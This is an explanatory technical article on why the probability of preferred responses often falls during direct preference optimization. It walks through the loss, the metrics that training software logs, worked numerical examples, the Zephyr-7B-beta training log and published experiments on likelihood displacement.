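# Falling probability of preferred responses during direct preference optimization: what training runs report

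## How DPO works and what its training logs record

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or AI rater preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences. Developers adopted DPO widely. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it.

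DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In many runs, both responses lose probability, but the preferred one loses less. The training loss still improves, even though the model becomes less likely to write the response that raters preferred. Understanding measurements of this fall requires some familiarity with the DPO loss and a few quantities that training software logs.

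### The probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

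The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model. The product of several hundred token probabilities is awkwardly small, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This sum is the log-probability of the response, measured in nats. A response the model is certain to give has a log-probability of 0, and every other response has a negative one. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.37, its log-probability is about -100 nats.

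A fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by $e$, about 2.7, and a fall of 20 nats divides it by roughly 485 million. If those 20 nats are spread over 100 tokens, however, the probability of a typical token falls only from about 0.37 to 0.30, for example. A long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one because the sum has more terms. The change in log-probability for the same responses during training is therefore more informative than a single value such as -300.

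### Preference pairs and the reference model

In each pair, the preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Both can come from the model being trained, in which case the data are on-policy, or from a fixed dataset that other models or people wrote. The raters need not be human. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

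Before DPO, developers usually train the model to reproduce given responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Unintentional Unalignment* that these responses may be unrelated to the preference pairs or may be the chosen responses from those pairs.

DPO involves the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which the loss measures change. The reference model is normally a copy of the model as it was just before DPO, so the two are identical at the first step.

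### The loss

The DPO loss comes from RLHF, and one step in the derivation bears directly on the falling probabilities. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to the preference data. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and beta ($\beta$) sets its strength. This problem has an exact solution:

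$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model's probability for each response is thus the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the difference between the response's log-probability under the best model and under the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

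The derivation next needs a link between rewards and preferences. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. This is convenient, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model: it is a sum over all possible responses. With the model in training in place of the ideal one, the loss for one pair, with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, is

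$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d^+ - d^-)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Here $d^+$ is the chosen response's log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model, and $d^-$ is the rejected response's log-ratio.

Each log-ratio is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model. It is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Multiplying the log-ratio by beta gives the response's implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, and it is the entire expression inside the outer brackets.

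The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to the margin gives the probability that the model, treated as a judge of responses, would pick the chosen one. At a margin of 0, this probability is one half and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the margin widens, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and never reaches zero.

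Beta determines how many nats of difference between the two log-probability changes produce a given margin. A margin of 3 takes a difference of 6 nats if beta is 0.5, 30 nats if it is 0.1 and 300 nats if it is 0.01. A smaller beta therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss flattens out. The loss has no separate penalty for this distance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint of RLHF enters only implicitly, through the reference model's place in the log-ratios. If both responses in a pair lose 40 nats, the margin and the loss stay the same.

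### What the software logs

Many DPO runs use TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, and many published plots use its metric names. The *DPO Trainer* documentation page defines these metrics and lists a default beta of 0.1.

| Name in the log | What it records, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|
| loss | the DPO loss |
| rewards/chosen | implicit reward of the chosen response |
| rewards/rejected | implicit reward of the rejected response |
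| rewards/margins | the margin |
| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward |
| logps/chosen | log-probability of the chosen response under the model in training |
| logps/rejected | log-probability of the rejected response under the model in training |

Despite their name, the rewards are not scores from any judge. They are rescaled changes in log-probability, and the sign of rewards/chosen shows at once whether the chosen responses have on average become more or less likely than under the reference model. Dividing by beta recovers the nats. In a forum thread titled *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a newcomer asked what it meant that rewards/chosen had climbed to 15 while rewards/rejected sank to -35. At the default beta, the chosen responses had gained 150 nats and the rejected ones had lost 350. (The same person went on to ask about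 TRL's option to train with an SFT loss, which raises the chosen response directly, so this may not have been plain DPO.)

Accuracy also compares changes. A pair counts as correct when the log-probability of the chosen response has risen more, or fallen less, than that of the rejected one. The rejected response may still be the more probable of the two, and accuracy can reach 100% even if every chosen response has become less probable.

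The logps entries are computed without a reference model or beta, so they are the most direct record of the fall. Hugging Face defines logps/chosen as the average log-probability of "the tokens in the chosen completion", which could mean an average per token or per response. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) specifies that each value is the log-probability of the whole response, averaged over pairs. Where a log is unclear, readers can compare logps/chosen with rewards/chosen. If the values are whole-response sums and the reference is the starting model, the change in logps/chosen since the start equals rewards/chosen divided by beta, provided that both cover the same pairs.

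When training starts from the reference model, the margin is beta times how much the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities has grown since training began. Any gap that existed before training doesn't count toward the margin, so only widening it lowers the loss. In the run that *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* logs, with the small model GPT-2 Medium, the chosen responses were already 11.7 nats more probable on average than the rejected ones at the first recorded epoch (one epoch is one pass through the data).

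Other tools log much the same quantities under different names, and not always consistently. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for the company's training service Tinker, shows a chosen_reward of 0.0536 and a rejected_reward of 0.0322 about 8% of the way through a run, so both kinds of response had become slightly more likely by then. The difference between the two rewards is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.00215, exactly a tenth of that. The logged loss of 0.684 fits the larger figure much better, so the smaller one was probably multiplied by a beta of 0.1 twice. Subtracting the two rewards is safer than relying on a logged margin.

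### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1, that training starts from the reference model, and that both responses in a pair begin at -100 nats.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | Implicit reward after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | -100 | -120 | -20 | -2 |
| Rejected response | -100 | -150 | -50 | -5 |

The margin has risen from 0 to -2 - (-5) = 3, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, and the accuracy metric counts the pair as correct. By these three measures the run is going well, but the chosen response has become $e^{20}$ times less likely. Only rewards/chosen and logps/chosen show this drop.

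The loss would be exactly the same if the chosen response had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had lost 20, or if the chosen response had gained 30 and the rejected one had not changed. Curves of the loss, margin or accuracy don't distinguish these runs, so a paper that plots only those curves doesn't show whether the probability of the chosen responses rose or fell.

### Why many readers expected a rise

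Many readers of the 2023 paper thought DPO makes preferred responses more likely and dispreferred ones less likely. The paper encourages this reading by explaining the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's weights, as the sum of two parts, one that increases the likelihood of the preferred response and another that decreases the likelihood of the dispreferred one. Later papers repeat the expectation. Razin and colleagues call it the intuitive outcome before they report the opposite, and Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, list a higher probability for the preferred response among the method's core objectives.

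The paper's description of the two parts is correct, but both parts act on the same weights, and the chosen and rejected responses often have much in common. Lowering the probability of the rejected response can therefore lower that of the chosen one by more than the first part raises it, depending on the model and the pair. The loss does not correct this later. The strength of the whole update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 once the margin reaches 3. When the two responses in the example reach -120 and -150, the update has less than a tenth of its original strength, and nothing else in the loss pulls the chosen response back towards -100.

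Cho and colleagues illustrate how little the loss constrains the chosen response's probability with an example in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. They map the loss over all possible values of the two probabilities and find that it is lowest where the rejected probability approaches zero, whatever the chosen probability is. The loss for particular values can be calculated using a beta of 0.1. Raising the chosen probability to 0.9, the maximum possible while the rejected one stays at 0.1, lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.653. Halving the chosen probability to 0.2 while reducing the rejected one to 0.001 lowers the loss further, to 0.517.

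That lopsidedness comes partly from using such a small example. A probability of 0.4 can gain less than one nat before it reaches its maximum of 1, whereas a response at -100 nats has plenty of room to rise. For responses of ordinary length, then, the shape of the loss allows the chosen probability to fall but doesn't determine whether it will. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. In a footnote to that definition, they note that minimizing the loss requires only that the gap between the two responses grow.

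Hugging Face now tells users in its documentation that DPO typically widens the margin by making dispreferred responses less likely, rather than by making preferred ones more likely. Lambert warns students of the same thing in *Lecture 6* of his course. He traces it to the $Z(x)$ that drops out of the derivation and gives the example of a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model.

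## What counts as a fall in the chosen log-probability

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before preference training with the model after it. Two conditions must hold. The loss over the training dataset $\mathcal{D}$ must be lower than at the start, and so must the average log-probability of the chosen responses:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{final}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{initial}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

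For a single pair, displacement means that the chosen response has a lower log-probability after training than before it.

The definition sets no minimum size for the fall, so an average drop of 0.1 nats qualifies. The condition on the loss excludes runs that broke down, for example because a very high learning rate left the model unable to write either response. A fall that meets the definition is not necessarily harmful. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one.

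Other papers use the term a little differently. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the condition on the loss with a rise in the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a stronger definition, in which DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero. A run in which the chosen log-probability settles 10 nats below its starting value fits Razin and colleagues' definition but not this stronger one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls the joint fall of both responses "absolute drift" and uses "squeezing" for cases where probability also concentrates on the model's high-confidence outputs.

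### Outcomes that resemble it

The table gives four invented pairs, all with a beta of 0.1 and the starting model as the reference model. Only the first pair shows likelihood displacement.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | -100 → -120 | -110 → -160 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Fall in the rejected response alone | -100 → -100 | -110 → -140 | 3 | 0.049 |
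| Shrinking margin | -100 → -90 | -110 → -90 | -1 | 1.313 |
| Wrong ranking | -100 → -95 | -80 → -90 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

The first two pairs end with the same margin and loss. In the third pair, the chosen response has become more likely, but training has gone badly because the rejected response has gained more.

The fourth pair shows a different, common problem. The rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one, as it was before training, although the chosen response has gained 5 nats and the loss has improved. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied this failure in three models, including Pythia 2.8B, an open model that they trained with DPO on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the loss on pairs held out of training was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had initially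 ranked wrongly had switched to the right order.

They also derived that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the loss on the pair must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ before the order switches. For the fourth pair $c$ is 20, so the threshold is 0.127, and a loss of 0.201 isn't low enough to switch the order. If $c$ were 60, the threshold would be 0.0025.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response often stayed more probable than the rejected one while the probability of both fell. A model can therefore rank a pair correctly throughout training and still become much less likely to write the chosen response, though displacement and wrong ranking can also occur together.

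### Where the comparison starts and which pairs it covers

Suppose the average log-probability of the chosen responses is -100 nats before DPO, rises to -92 by step 300 and ends at -97. A plot starting at step 300 would show only the 5-nat decline from the peak, but the final value is still 3 nats higher than before training, so this is not likelihood displacement.

Some logs have no reading from before training. In the GPT-2 Medium run from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, the chosen log-probability went from -247.2 at epoch 1 to -308.3 at epoch 1,000, a drop of 61 nats. The full change from before training could be somewhat larger or smaller.

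The average can also move in the opposite direction from most of the pairs. If nine chosen responses gain 2 nats each and a tenth loses 40, the average falls by 2.2 nats, and the dataset counts as displaced although 90% of its chosen responses became more likely. If six responses lose 1 nat each and four gain 5, the average rises by 1.4 nats although most of the responses became less likely. Published results are usually averages. Razin and colleagues, for instance, trained models on subsets of 512 pairs and reported the change in the mean for each subset, so the share of pairs that fell is unknown.

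Whether a run counts as showing a fall can also depend on whether the pairs measured were in the training data. A model that partly memorizes its training responses might raise the chosen ones from -100 to -80 while similar responses outside the training data fall from -100 to -105. Razin and colleagues' definition refers to the training dataset, so this run would not count, but many logs contain only held-out values. The GPT-2 Medium figures come from 100 training pairs that the model saw up to 1,000 times, so a drop of 61 nats there isn't directly comparable with an equal drop on new pairs.

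### Units

A fall of 20 nats makes a typical token about 10% less probable if the response has 200 tokens, and 63% less probable if it has 20.

Using per-token means instead of sums can reverse the direction of an average change. For example, if a 400-token response loses 40 nats and a 10-token response gains 5, the average sum falls by 17.5 nats. The average per-token value rises by 0.2, because the short response counts as much as the long one. Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal in rankings. A Zephyr 7B model trained with DPO gave the preferred response the higher total probability in 42% of pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the higher per-token probability in 54%. They caution that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so the normalized figure may have little practical meaning. This is a reason to prefer sums when judging whether the model has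 become less likely to write a response, and to report the response lengths with them. Readers also need to know which loss was used, because Hugging Face's TRL includes a variant that divides by the number of tokens.

Some researchers track probability itself instead of its logarithm. Cho and colleagues do so when they ask whether the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability to other outputs. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a short response rises from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 while a long one falls from -100 to -110 nats, the average probability goes up and the average log-probability goes down by about 5 nats. Average probability is almost useless for responses of several hundred tokens, since every value is close to zero. It is easier to interpret for one-word answers. In one set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes"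 to "No" on a single prompt at a time. The largest drop in the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten prompts, was from 0.99 to 0.03. That is only about 3.5 nats, but it means the model had almost stopped giving the chosen answer.

A fall in the chosen log-probability should be measured from its value at the start of training. A model that goes from -200 to -250 nats has lost 50, even though it ends higher than a model that rises from -310 to -300. The implicit reward measures the change from the reference model, which in TRL is the starting model unless the user supplies another. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of -100 under a user-supplied reference, -90 under the starting model and -95 after DPO. With a beta of 0.1, rewards/chosen ends at +0.5 even though the response has lost 5 nats during training.

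Rewards from runs with different betas are on different scales. A chosen reward of -2 at a beta of 0.5 is a fall of 4 nats, while -0.5 at a beta of 0.01 is a fall of 50 nats. On a shared plot of rewards, the much larger fall would look smaller. Some papers leave beta out of the reward, including *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), in which a reward of -2 means a fall of 2 nats.

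The sign of the reward doesn't depend on beta. That study compared 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training length on a benchmark for customer-service agents, and found the sign of the chosen reward more useful for choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy.

### The Zephyr-7B-beta log

Zephyr-7B-beta is a chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, with a public log detailed enough to work through in full. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) report that they first trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

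Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* lists results on held-out pairs. The first and third rows below come from the card, and the other two follow from them.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward at the end | -4.52 | -8.32 |
| Change in nats (reward divided by beta) | -45.2 | -83.2 |
| Log-probability at the end | -299.5 | -340.2 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | -254.2 | -257.0 |

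Dividing the change in chosen reward by beta gives the change in chosen log-probability. Tunstall and colleagues report a beta of 0.1. Between steps 100 and 5,800 of the log, the chosen reward fell by 4.559 and the chosen log-probability by 45.59 nats, and the ratio of 0.100 confirms that value. It also means the log-probabilities are sums over whole responses, not per-token means.

The chosen responses thus became $e^{45}$ times less likely (as a geometric average), and the log-probability of the rejected ones fell nearly twice as far. The card doesn't give response lengths, but if the chosen responses averaged 200 tokens, a typical token would have lost about 20% of its probability. The average margin in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses grew from 2.7 nats before DPO to 40.7 nats after it, even though both kinds of response became less probable.

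#### A loss above its starting value

The final held-out loss is 0.7496, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model, even though the average margin is 3.80 and the accuracy is 78%. If every pair had a margin of 3.80, the loss would be 0.022.

The logged accuracy, average margin and average loss are compatible because the loss on a correct pair stays between 0 and 0.693, while the loss on a wrong pair grows almost in step with the size of its negative margin, without limit. Suppose that 50 pairs out of 64 have a margin of 5.8 and the other 14 have a margin of -3.4. The accuracy is then 78%, the average margin 3.79 and the average loss 0.75, nearly all of it from the 14 wrong pairs. The real margins must be more varied than this.

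Every accuracy in the log is a multiple of 1/64, so the reward averages were probably computed on only 64 pairs, though the loss may cover more. A single pair changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so small changes from one row to the next deserve little weight.

Whether this run counts also depends on the definition. By the end, the average margin on held-out pairs had risen and the chosen responses had become less likely, which fits the wording in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. The run would fail Razin and colleagues' test if it were applied to held-out pairs, because the loss on those pairs rose. The loss on the training pairs fell, to 0.0054 in the last row, but the log doesn't include chosen log-probabilities for those pairs.

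#### The path of the fall

The log has an entry for every 100 steps. The rows below convert the rewards into nats.

| Step | Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Chosen, change in nats | Rejected, change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.610 | +0.4 | -1.9 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.554 | 0.496 | -0.2 | -15.3 |
| 1,900 | 0.98 | 0.497 | 0.529 | -5.3 | -19.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 0.092 | 0.537 | -11.4 | -31.6 |
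| 3,800 | 1.96 | 0.135 | 0.602 | -18.7 | -42.4 |
| 4,000 | 2.07 | 0.022 | 0.652 | -29.9 | -60.2 |
| 5,800 | 2.99 | 0.005 | 0.752 | -45.2 | -83.1 |

The first entry is a chosen reward of +0.04, or a gain of 0.4 nats. The reward dips below zero at step 200, recovers at step 300 and stays negative from step 400 on. The early gain was so small that measuring the fall from the peak rather than the start makes almost no difference here.

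The held-out loss is also lowest at step 400. By then the log-probability of the chosen responses had barely changed, while that of the rejected responses had fallen by 15 nats, so almost all of the improvement came from the rejected responses. Someone who stopped training there would have reported a fall only in the rejected responses.

The log-probability of the chosen responses then fell unevenly. It was 10.1 nats below the reference at step 1,300 but only 4.6 below at step 1,700. The lasting drops came just after the second and third epochs began, when training returned to the same pairs and the training loss fell sharply. There were also drops of about 6 nats within 100 steps in the middle of an epoch, but much of each drop was soon reversed. Nearly 60% of the total fall came in the third epoch, although the learning rate was lowest then. Tunstall and colleagues had noticed strong overfitting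 after one epoch, with perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but kept the three-epoch model because it did best on a chat benchmark.

The size of the fall depends on which row of the log is reported. At step 2,000 the held-out loss is still well below 0.693 and the chosen responses are down 11 nats, so both of Razin and colleagues' conditions hold even on held-out pairs. From step 4,500 the loss stays above 0.693, and the fall is more than three times as large as at step 2,000. Comparing models by their final log-probabilities can also mislead. In a related log, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* ends with a chosen log-probability of -336.2, lower than Zephyr-7B-beta's, but its chosen reward is only -0.86.

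### What a report needs to state

For a reported fall to be comparable with others, readers need:

- the chosen log-probability before training and at the end, with the peak if there was one
- beta, and whether the reported rewards include it
- the reference model, if it differs from the starting model
- whether the pairs come from the training data or are held out, and how many there are
- whether log-probabilities are sums or per-token means, and the average response length
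- the share of pairs that fell, as well as the average change
- the loss on the same pairs

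## How often and how far the chosen log-probability falls

Few published DPO runs include all of these details, and nobody appears to have surveyed them all, so the share of runs in which the chosen log-probability falls is unknown. The evidence consists of reports going back to early 2024 and a smaller number of runs with usable figures.

### Who has reported a fall

When Razin and colleagues named the effect in October 2024, they cited six earlier papers that had reported both responses losing probability during training. The earliest is *Smaug*, which Pal and colleagues published in February 2024. Later papers credit it with analyzing pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens, and with introducing DPO-Positive, a modified loss meant to keep the preferred response from losing probability. Papers by Tajwar, Pang, Liu and their colleagues followed in April and May. Rafailov, the first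 author of the original DPO paper, also reported the fall in 2024.

These groups disagreed about the cause. Tajwar and colleagues suspected limited model capacity, Pal and colleagues suspected the large number of training samples or tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues suspected the SFT stage before DPO. But several groups had seen the chosen log-probability fall, so a bug in one group's code is an unlikely explanation.

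By 2025, researchers were describing the fall as a known defect of DPO. *Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) calls it a critical limitation, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common and concerning form of over-optimization. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes it more cautiously, and its plain-DPO results across eight combinations of model and dataset range from a severe fall to a small rise.

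Some papers use the term "likelihood displacement" loosely. *ACPO* (2026) applies it to a DPO run on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The chosen reward rose early in that run, declined after about step 1,000 and ended at about +2, while the rejected reward ended at -25. If the reference was the starting model, the chosen responses gained probability overall, so the run doesn't fit Razin and colleagues' definition.

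#### Why published runs may not be typical

Nearly all of these papers propose a remedy, so the researchers have good reason to choose a baseline model, dataset and training length that produce a marked fall, even if they then report it accurately. Researchers whose chosen responses gained probability have little reason to plot the curve. Some falls must also go unreported because researchers look only at the margin or the accuracy. Published curves probably still overstate how often the chosen log-probability falls, but nobody can say by how much.

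Im and colleagues add a penalty to DPO that discourages changes in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Their plotted curves show that the penalty kept the chosen responses about as likely as before in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their appendix gives the average change per token for two other models, and in both it was more negative with the penalty than without it: -0.48 nats against -0.30 in Mistral 7B Instruct, and -0.38 against -0.16 in OLMo 7B. The runs with the penalty used about three times the learning rate, so the difference may not be due to the penalty alone. Still, the Llama curves alone give a different impression of both the problem and the remedy than the three models together.

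Runs carried out for some other purpose are less open to this bias. For example, Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B-beta as a chat model and had no remedy to promote, and its log shows the chosen log-probability falling by 45 nats on held-out pairs. Evidence about larger developers is more indirect. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an NLL term to the loss to steady the model's output distribution, and cites Meta's report on Llama 3 as a precedent. Meta's use of such a term suggests that its developers were worried about a problem of this kind, but it doesn't show how large any fall was.

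### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues also tested about the smallest setting in which the fall could occur. They took 1,000 prompts about whether the end justifies the means from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can accept or reject as its own. The chosen and rejected responses were single tokens, such as "Yes" and "No".

Razin and colleagues first trained the models with SFT for one epoch on one-word answers. They then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-7. They ran DPO ten times for each pair of answers, picking a new random prompt each time, and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, which left at least five runs per pair. Learning rates half as large and five times as large gave similar results.

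The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the surviving runs. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment without SFT.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | After SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
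| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

After SFT, the drops range from 0.21 to 0.96. In these runs the model was trained on one prompt with one token to learn, so the fall can't depend on long responses or on interference between training examples. It doesn't depend on SFT either. Razin and colleagues also tried IPO, a related loss that targets a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one. With IPO, the drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, at a tenth of the learning rate.

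These figures measure the fall from a peak, not from the start of training. Other results show how much each token's probability had risen since the start. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" was 0.87 higher than at the start after 5 steps, but only 0.18 higher after 100. It must have started near 0.09, peaked at 0.96 and ended at about 0.27. The low start makes sense because "Yes" was one of five affirmative words that the researchers had randomly assigned as SFT labels.

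With the same pair of answers, the chosen token's probability in Gemma 2B followed a similar path, rising from about 0.06 to 0.99 and then falling to 0.77. When "No" was preferred over "Never", the probability of "No" ended 0.84 higher than at the start, despite a temporary drop from 0.65 to 0.44. In at least three of the six cases, the chosen token was on average more probable after 100 steps than before training. By Razin and colleagues' definition, those averages don't show likelihood displacement.

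In the most dramatic case, Llama 3 8B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it can't have started above 0.47. Measured from the start, the fall to 0.03 is at most 0.44, less than half of the 0.96 in the headline result. In OLMo 1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", most of the probability went to " no", with a leading space and a lowercase "n", a change that a user would hardly notice.

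The experiment shows that a chosen token can lose nearly all of its probability while the loss falls at every step. It provides much less evidence about how often the chosen log-probability ends an ordinary run below where it started.

### A small model and two larger ones

The plain-DPO baseline in *Gradient-Gated DPO* is closer to ordinary practice. It started from an SFT version of Pythia 410M, a small open model, and used about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training ran for five epochs with a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and batches of four pairs. By the end, the chosen log-probability had fallen by 11.90 nats and the rejected one by 26.35.

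The figure of 11.90 averages over the original chosen response and several variants that were not training targets, including a paraphrase and a reformatted version. A model could in principle maintain the probability of the exact chosen text and still lose probability on the paraphrases.

An appendix to the same paper gives a second baseline, for the same model and amount of training, in which the chosen log-probability falls by only 4.84 nats. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two numbers, though the smaller one may cover only the original responses. The chosen responses became less likely by both figures, and the fall in this run is best quoted as a range of about 5 to 12 nats.

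The paper repeats the comparison with larger models. The table shows the changes in log-probability, in nats, for the three models that have figures for both chosen and rejected responses.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | -11.90 | -26.35 | 14.45 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | -6.24 | -10.45 | 4.21 |
| LLaMA 7B | -0.06 | -0.88 | 0.82 |

*Gradient-Gated DPO* concludes from results like these that model size doesn't by itself determine the fall. That is fair, since two models of about 7 billion parameters behaved very differently. But LLaMA 7B is a weak example of a run without a fall, because DPO barely changed that model. The log-probabilities of its chosen and rejected responses both hardly moved, and the gap between them grew by less than one nat. At a beta of 0.1, that is a margin of 0.08, which lowers the loss on a pair from 0.693 to only about 0.65.

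Dividing the chosen fall by the rejected fall helps separate these cases. For every nat the rejected responses lost, the chosen ones lost 0.45 in Pythia 410M and 0.60 in Qwen1.5 7B. The ratio was 0.54 for Zephyr-7B-beta, although its total fall was several times larger. It was 0.07 for LLaMA 7B, but the log-probabilities moved so little there that the ratio is not very informative.

On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, plain DPO again lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses for Pythia 410M (by 7.33 nats) but raised it slightly for LLaMA 7B (by 1.13 nats). The paper's abstract and headline figures emphasize the falls.

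### Iterative training

The runs above train on a fixed set of pairs. In iterative training, developers train the model, use it to write new responses, rank them, and train again on the new pairs. Shen and colleagues did this with Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote new instructions and several candidate responses to each. A separate ranking model, PairRM, picked the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. Each round trained for one epoch on 20,000 pairs with a learning rate of 5e-7, and the newest model became the reference for the next round.

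Both the chosen and the rejected log-probabilities fell during training. The loss in this case was not plain DPO but a variant that Shen and colleagues call α-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the DPO loss. With a positive $\alpha$, the model has to widen the gap more on pairs where the reference model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and less where it gives the chosen response a lower probability. As in DPO, the loss doesn't prevent the log-probability of the chosen response from falling.

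Shen and colleagues found that benchmark results improved despite the fall. They read the falling probabilities as a sign that the model was moving away from its earlier outputs. That reading has some mathematics behind it. If responses come from the reference model itself, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

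A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model lowers, on average, the log-probability of responses it generated before the change. If developers sample two responses to each prompt from the original model and keep both, the expected average of the chosen and rejected rewards must be zero or below on prompts outside the training data. The chosen responses can still gain probability, but only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. Picking the best and worst of several candidates, as Shen and colleagues did, loosens this constraint, but log-probabilities still tend to fall.

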